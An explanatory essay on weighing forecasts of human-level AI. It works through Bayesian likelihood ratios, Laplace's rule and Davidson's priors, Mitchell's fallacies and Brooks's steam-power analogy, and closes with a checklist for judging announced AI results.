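The grades for *AI 2027* cover a single forecast, but sceptics often argue from the whole record. Experts have predicted human-level machines since the 1950s and been wrong, they say, so the people predicting them now are probably wrong too. Muehlhauser studied the old forecasts partly to find out whether this follows. The argument conflates the experts' failed predictions, which are evidence about the experts, with the failure of seventy years of research to produce human-level machines, which is evidence about how hard the task is. The evidence about the task would be just as strong if Simon had never made his forecast.

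### When an expert says "twenty years"

Let *A* mean that human-level machines will arrive within twenty years, and let *S* mean that an expert says they will. Bayes' rule gives the effect of hearing *S*:

odds of *A* afterwards = odds of *A* before × P(*S* | *A*) / P(*S* | not *A*)

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4. The fraction at the end, called the likelihood ratio, is how often experts would make the statement if it were true divided by how often they would make it if it were false. Here are three invented cases for a listener who initially gives the statement a 20% chance of being true.

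| Experts say "twenty years" if it is true | If it is false | Likelihood ratio | Chance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 60% | 1 | 20% |
| 60% | 30% | 2 | 33% |
| 30% | 60% | 0.5 | 11% |

If experts say "twenty years" whatever the facts, their prediction has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is no evidence that the machines are either near or far off. Suppose a listener raised her probability that the machines are near from 20% to 50% because of the experts' prediction, then learned that they always say this. She should return to 20%. To go lower, she would have to believe that experts are less likely to predict success when it is near than when it is far off.

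Old forecasts can supply only half of the likelihood ratio, because they were made when human-level machines were more than twenty years away. In Donald Michie's 1972 poll, 17 of 63 computer scientists, or about 27%, expected such machines within twenty years, and none existed by 1992. Nobody has a matching figure for a time when that prediction was true. The ratio would be 63/17, or about 3.7, if every expert made the prediction then, and 1 if only 27% did.

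For forecasts that become famous, the ratio is probably closer to 1, because people quote bold predictions at any time. Even Claude Shannon, whose written forecasts were among the most careful of the period, made a bold prediction. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes him as saying in 1961 that he "confidently" expected something close to a science-fiction robot within 10 or 15 years.

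There is a little evidence that experts fail to foresee success when it is near. Rémi Coulom predicted that computers would need about ten more years to win at Go, but they needed two, and most forecasters expected an olympiad gold medal later than it came. But these forecasts were about single tests. They are a reason to expect some surprises, but only a weak reason to treat a confident forecast as a sign of failure.

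Muehlhauser also doubts that experts repeated the mistake as often as people think. He found that after about 1973, few of them discussed human-level machines as a medium-term prospect. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about "expert systems", programs that apply rules gathered from specialists to one commercial problem. Mitchell counts the same years as a second "AI spring" and points to large government programmes in Japan and the United States that had much broader aims. If Muehlhauser is right about the researchers, the field was badly wrong once and then grew cautious, so a new round of predictions that human-level machines will arrive soon is more informative than it would be if researchers had made such predictions habitually.

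Some current forecasts are also much shorter than twenty years. According to Redwood Research, Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, so its forecast can be checked soon. By "powerful AI" it meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. None of Michie's respondents chose even five years, so the old habit of predicting twenty does not explain Anthropic's forecast. But a company that sells AI has its own reasons to announce rapid success, and the ratio depends on how often such companies would make this forecast if it were false.

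### Counting the years of failure

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. The same reasoning works for something that has never happened. Epoch AI describes the version for human-level AI as a series of yearly trials, each with the same unknown chance of success.

The calculation needs a prior, a starting opinion about that unknown chance. Say that the prior gives research a chance of 1/*k* in its first year. One convenient kind of prior behaves like a record of *k* imaginary trials, of which one succeeded and *k* − 1 failed. Each real failure adds one more trial to the record, so after *n* failed years the chance for the next year is 1/(*n* + *k*). The chance of failing in all of the next *m* years is then

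(*n*+*k*−1)/(*n*+*k*) × (*n*+*k*)/(*n*+*k*+1) × … × (*n*+*k*+*m*−2)/(*n*+*k*+*m*−1)

Each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it, leaving (*n*+*k*−1)/(*n*+*k*+*m*−1). The chance of at least one success is 1 minus this:

*m* / (*n* + *m* + *k* − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case *k* = 2, with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. If research began with the Dartmouth project in 1956, *n* is 9 in 1965, when Simon reprinted his forecast, and 70 in 2026.

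| First-year chance | 1965 to 1985 | Twenty years from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 67% | 22% |
| 1/50 | 26% | 14% |
| 1/100 | 16% | 11% |
| 1/300 | 6% | 5% |
| 1/1000 | 2% | 2% |

The prior matters so much because its imaginary failures are added to the real ones. In the top row, there are seventy real failures and only one imaginary one, so the estimate falls by two thirds between 1965 and 2026. With *k* = 300, which represents someone who always expected a long wait, the same seventy are added to 299 imaginary failures, and the estimate drops by only one percentage point.

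No value of *k* produces a figure above about 22% for the next twenty years, so anyone who thinks human-level machines are more likely than not by then needs further evidence, from what current systems can do or how fast they are improving. But the failures since 1956 cannot justify a figure of 2% either. That figure comes from the prior in the bottom row of the table, which gave research only an even chance of success in its first 999 years. A sceptic may have good reasons, independent of those failures, for choosing such a prior.

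### How Davidson chose a prior

Laplace's rule is a poor choice here. Tom Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, points out that it implies a 91% chance of success in the first ten years of research. That figure also depends on an arbitrary choice of one year as the length of a trial. Two-year trials would give 83%, and one-month trials 99%. The rule does no better outside AI, since it would give a new building that has stood for a month an even chance of coming down within about another month.

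Davidson's alternative was to look for reference classes, groups of past cases that resemble the development of AI in some way. He was forecasting programs that can do virtually any *cognitive* task as well as a person and as cheaply, which leaves out manual work. Four classes gave him rough values for the first-year chance:

- Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build. He listed 11 that succeeded, after a median of 75 years. Allowing for the failures missing from such a list, he put the chance at 1/300, or 1/50 on an optimistic view.
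- Developments that transformed work and society. Assuming that history contains two, he got a chance below 1/130.
- Well-known mathematical conjectures, which mathematicians resolve at a rate of about 1 in 170 a year. He had the best data for this class but thought it the least like AI.
- Other transformative technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020. Too high a chance would imply that several of them will arrive every decade, so he kept it below 1/100.

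He settled on about 1/300, which gives a 25% chance of success in the first hundred years. He called all four arguments fairly weak and thought a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more. Based on the table above, a factor of three either way changes the twenty-year figure to about 2% or 11%.

Years are also a crude measure of effort, since far more people work on AI now than in 1960. Davidson therefore tried counting each 1% increase in the total amount of research as a trial. American research as a whole had grown by about 4.3% a year, and he estimated that AI research was growing by about 11%. A year of AI research then contains roughly two and a half times as many trials as an ordinary year. For the 16 years from 2021 to 2036, after 64 years of failure, the simple formula gives 16/(64 + 16 + 299), or 4.2%. If every year counts as 2.5 years, it gives

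40 / (160 + 40 + 299) ≈ 8%

which agrees with his own result. More effort raises the chance of success, but it also means that more attempts have already failed, so the figure less than doubles.

He did the same for computing power, counting each 1% increase in the largest amount used to train a system as a trial. This gave 15%, partly because he put half the weight on versions that start counting trials only when computers comparable to a brain became affordable, which leaves out most of the failures. He then averaged all these methods, allowed some chance that the goal is impossible, and arrived at 8% by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%.

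Davidson added that anyone who could rule out success by 2025 should lower the 8% to 4.6%. No system met his definition by then, so the lower figure now applies if research and computing have grown as he projected. Davidson deliberately left the capabilities of AI systems out of the model, so its estimate is a starting point, and the debate about current systems is over how far to adjust it.

### Is the present different?

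A person who starts from the 5% that a prior of 1/300 gives needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 18 to reach an even chance. Someone who starts from Laplace's 22% needs a ratio of only about 3.5. People who expect human-level machines soon think that recent progress supplies this evidence. Sceptics reply that people in every period had reasons to expect success soon. This is a good reply to any reason that was just as present before an earlier disappointment, but not to a new one. Evidence that turns up whether or not success is near has a likelihood ratio of about 1.

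Error rates on ImageNet had already fallen steeply by 2016, when Geoffrey Hinton advised people to stop training radiologists. Mitchell recalls that Business Insider predicted that same year that there would be 10 million self-driving cars by 2020. The networks had improved as much as the scores suggested, but the jobs involved a lot that the benchmarks didn't test. The rise on the hardest FrontierMath problems, from about 5% to 97.6% in fourteen months, was steeper and on much harder problems, but it still doesn't establish that a model can do a job.

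METR's time horizons are better evidence than Simon had in 1957, because they put many tasks on one scale and show a trend over years. Simon had only a handful of programs, and the one trend his colleagues reported, a steep rise in search time with each step of a proof, was evidence against his predictions. But METR's trend mainly helps predict performance on similar tasks, mostly in software. On freelance projects, an agent's success did not depend on how long the work took a person.

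AI also had paying customers in the 1980s. By 1986 an expert system called R1, which worked out the components needed for computer orders, was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year, according to the textbook that Muehlhauser quotes. The chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development. Mitchell writes that expert systems then proved brittle, because the specialists' rules left out the common sense that the specialists applied without noticing. In 1984 the AI researcher Drew McDermott had warned of a coming "AI winter", which arrived about five years later. Customers show that a product is useful, as R1 was, but their connection with progress is indirect. Their revenue pays for larger computers and more researchers, which in Davidson's model means more trials each year.

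Breadth is the feature of current systems that is most plausibly new. Even the General Problem Solver needed a person to describe each new subject to it, whereas a language model takes its tasks in ordinary words. Most people would not have expected to see such breadth first if human-level machines were still many decades away. Sceptics can fairly point out that the best agent completed only about 16% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, all of which were computer work.

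Higher benchmark scores, longer horizons and growing sales all result from language models getting better, so counting them as separate evidence exaggerates their force. Three pieces of evidence with ratios of 2.6 would have a combined ratio of almost 18 only if they were independent. The breadth of the models and the speed of their improvement seem to justify a substantial increase from 5%, but its size depends on judgements that no record of past forecasts can settle.

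### Mitchell's four fallacies

Mitchell argues that researchers are overconfident because they share four mistaken assumptions. One is that narrow and general intelligence lie on a single continuum, so that any success counts as progress towards general intelligence. Hubert Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy, and his brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Early AI researchers made the same mistake about chess. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, they believed that whoever understood great chess playing would have reached the core of human thought. Deep Blue showed that they were wrong, because it could only play chess. The comparison with Deep Blue fits language models less well, because they could do more kinds of task as they improved.

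Another mistake is to assume that what people find hard must be hard for machines. The reverse is often true, a pattern called Moravec's paradox after the roboticist Hans Moravec. People see and walk without effort because evolution refined those abilities over a very long time, and they are mostly unaware of how complicated seeing and walking are. In 2016 Andrew Ng wrote that AI could probably soon automate any mental task that takes a person less than a second, which Mitchell considers a vast underestimate of what happens in that second. Her own examples of the hardest things for machines included carrying on a conversation, which they could soon do, but the rest of the pattern has held up very well. In 2026 GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest problems, while the winning entry in the 2025 household-robot contest scored 26%. Anyone who infers from the first result that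 machines will soon do all human work is making the mistake Mitchell describes.

Mitchell takes the phrase "wishful mnemonics" from McDermott, who complained in 1976 that programmers named parts of their programs with words such as UNDERSTAND and then believed the names. He suggested calling the code G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it understood something. Mitchell applies the same complaint to benchmarks. When programs outscored people on a "reading comprehension" test, journalists wrote headlines saying that computers read better than people, although the test covered a small part of reading and allowed shortcuts. "Cat neuron" is a name of this kind, and so is ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize had to explain that a nearly perfect score on that benchmark did not amount to artificial general intelligence, which is what the "AGI" in its name stands for.

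The fourth assumption is that intelligence is all in the brain, so a large enough computer with the right software will have it. Mitchell cites research suggesting that human thought depends on the body and the emotions. This is her least convincing point, because the research is about how people think, and a machine may get the same results in another way. Language models have no bodies, and they already do much of the work with documents that Hinton once said would need far bigger networks. A machine would still need a body to do manual work, whether or not thought depends on one.

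These are reasons to distrust certain inferences, and they give no date. Mitchell did make one forecast in mid-2021, when she wrote that the cycle of AI springs and winters would probably continue. No winter has followed so far, but McDermott's warning took about five years to come true, so it is too early to call her forecast wrong.

Sceptics have also been wrong. Since 2012, many forecasts of when AI would pass particular tests have been too late, some by many years. If past errors disqualified a whole camp, they would disqualify both sceptics and optimists.

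### Steam engines

A method can also succeed for a long time and then stop. Brooks (2026), in *Does until it doesn’t and doesn’t until it does*, gives steam power as an example. Steam engines began pumping water out of coal mines in 1712, and an improvement more than fifty years later made them efficient enough to run factories. Steamships could carry cargo across an ocean at a profit by about 1838, and the steam turbine of 1884 made it possible to generate electricity on a large scale. Then the new uses stopped. Cars came to use petrol engines instead, and steam was unsuitable for aircraft. Brooks thinks neural networks and reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful actions, may run out of new uses in the same way, though he says nobody knows when.

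His example supports less pessimism than a sceptic might hope. People kept finding major new uses for steam for almost two centuries, so anyone who had said in 1800 that it had no more to offer would have been about a hundred years early. Neural networks have already been written off too soon once, in the 1990s. A method may also stop producing advances after it has reached a given goal as easily as before.

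Brooks also argues that new technologies take decades of work to become practical, so researchers should be developing successors to current methods now. If current methods are enough, human-level machines could come fairly soon, but if they are not, the wait for a replacement could be very long. A forecaster who takes both possibilities seriously may give a median date that falls between them, in a period when she thinks success is rather unlikely. Readers would learn more from the two possibilities and their probabilities than from the median.

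### Questions for the next announcement

Forecasts take decades to check, but an announced result can be examined at once. It helps to fix the wording of the claim first. The Los Angeles Times' *A leading roboticist punctures the hype about self-driving cars* (2026) reports Brooks's complaint that promoters keep their promises by redefining them. A "self-driving car" originally had no driver on board and no remote driver either. Once the claim is fixed, six questions cover most of what went wrong in the cases since 1958:

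- Who tested it? Developers choose favourable conditions even when they are honest.
- On what unseen cases? A system may have memorised the examples it trained on.
- Against which baseline? Wang's simple algorithm made the Logic Theorist look much less impressive.
- How reliably does it work? One success shows only that success is possible.
- With what help? People, labels and surrounding software can all do part of the work.
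- Does the ability transfer to other tasks and conditions? Error rates for wildlife photographs doubled when the cameras were new.

| Question | Perceptron, 1958 | Cat network, 2012 | Astra on ARC-AGI-3, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tested it? | Its inventor, with Navy funding | Its developers; a partly overlapping group repeated the work | ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark |
| On what unseen cases? | Unclear whether the 100 squares were new | Pictures not used in training, but used to choose the unit and its threshold | Games whose goals and rules it had to work out |
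| Against which baseline? | None given; guessing gets about 50 of 100 | Always answering "no": 64.8% | People can solve every game; GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the standard harness |
| How reliably? | 97 of 100 squares | 74.8% of pictures | 62.7% in the standard harness, 99.9% at best with OpenAI's features |
| With what help? | In the simpler design, a person forced the right responses during training | 10,000 labelled cat faces to find the unit | Its own notes in the standard harness; preserved reasoning and condensed history in the other |
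| Does it transfer? | Not tested, even on telling shapes apart | Other objects only after training with labels, and then 15.8% correct | Not tested by the games, which have fixed rules and definite goals |

Astra's result is by far the best supported of the three. An outside organisation ran the games, published the lower score alongside the higher one and compared the model's actions with people's. Outsiders still cannot check how many similar games were in the model's training data.

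Evidence that Astra's ability transfers has to come from other tests. Its FrontierMath score is evidence of breadth, but a game and a mathematics problem both have a definite goal that someone else has set. Neither score shows how well the model would do in work that includes deciding on the goal.
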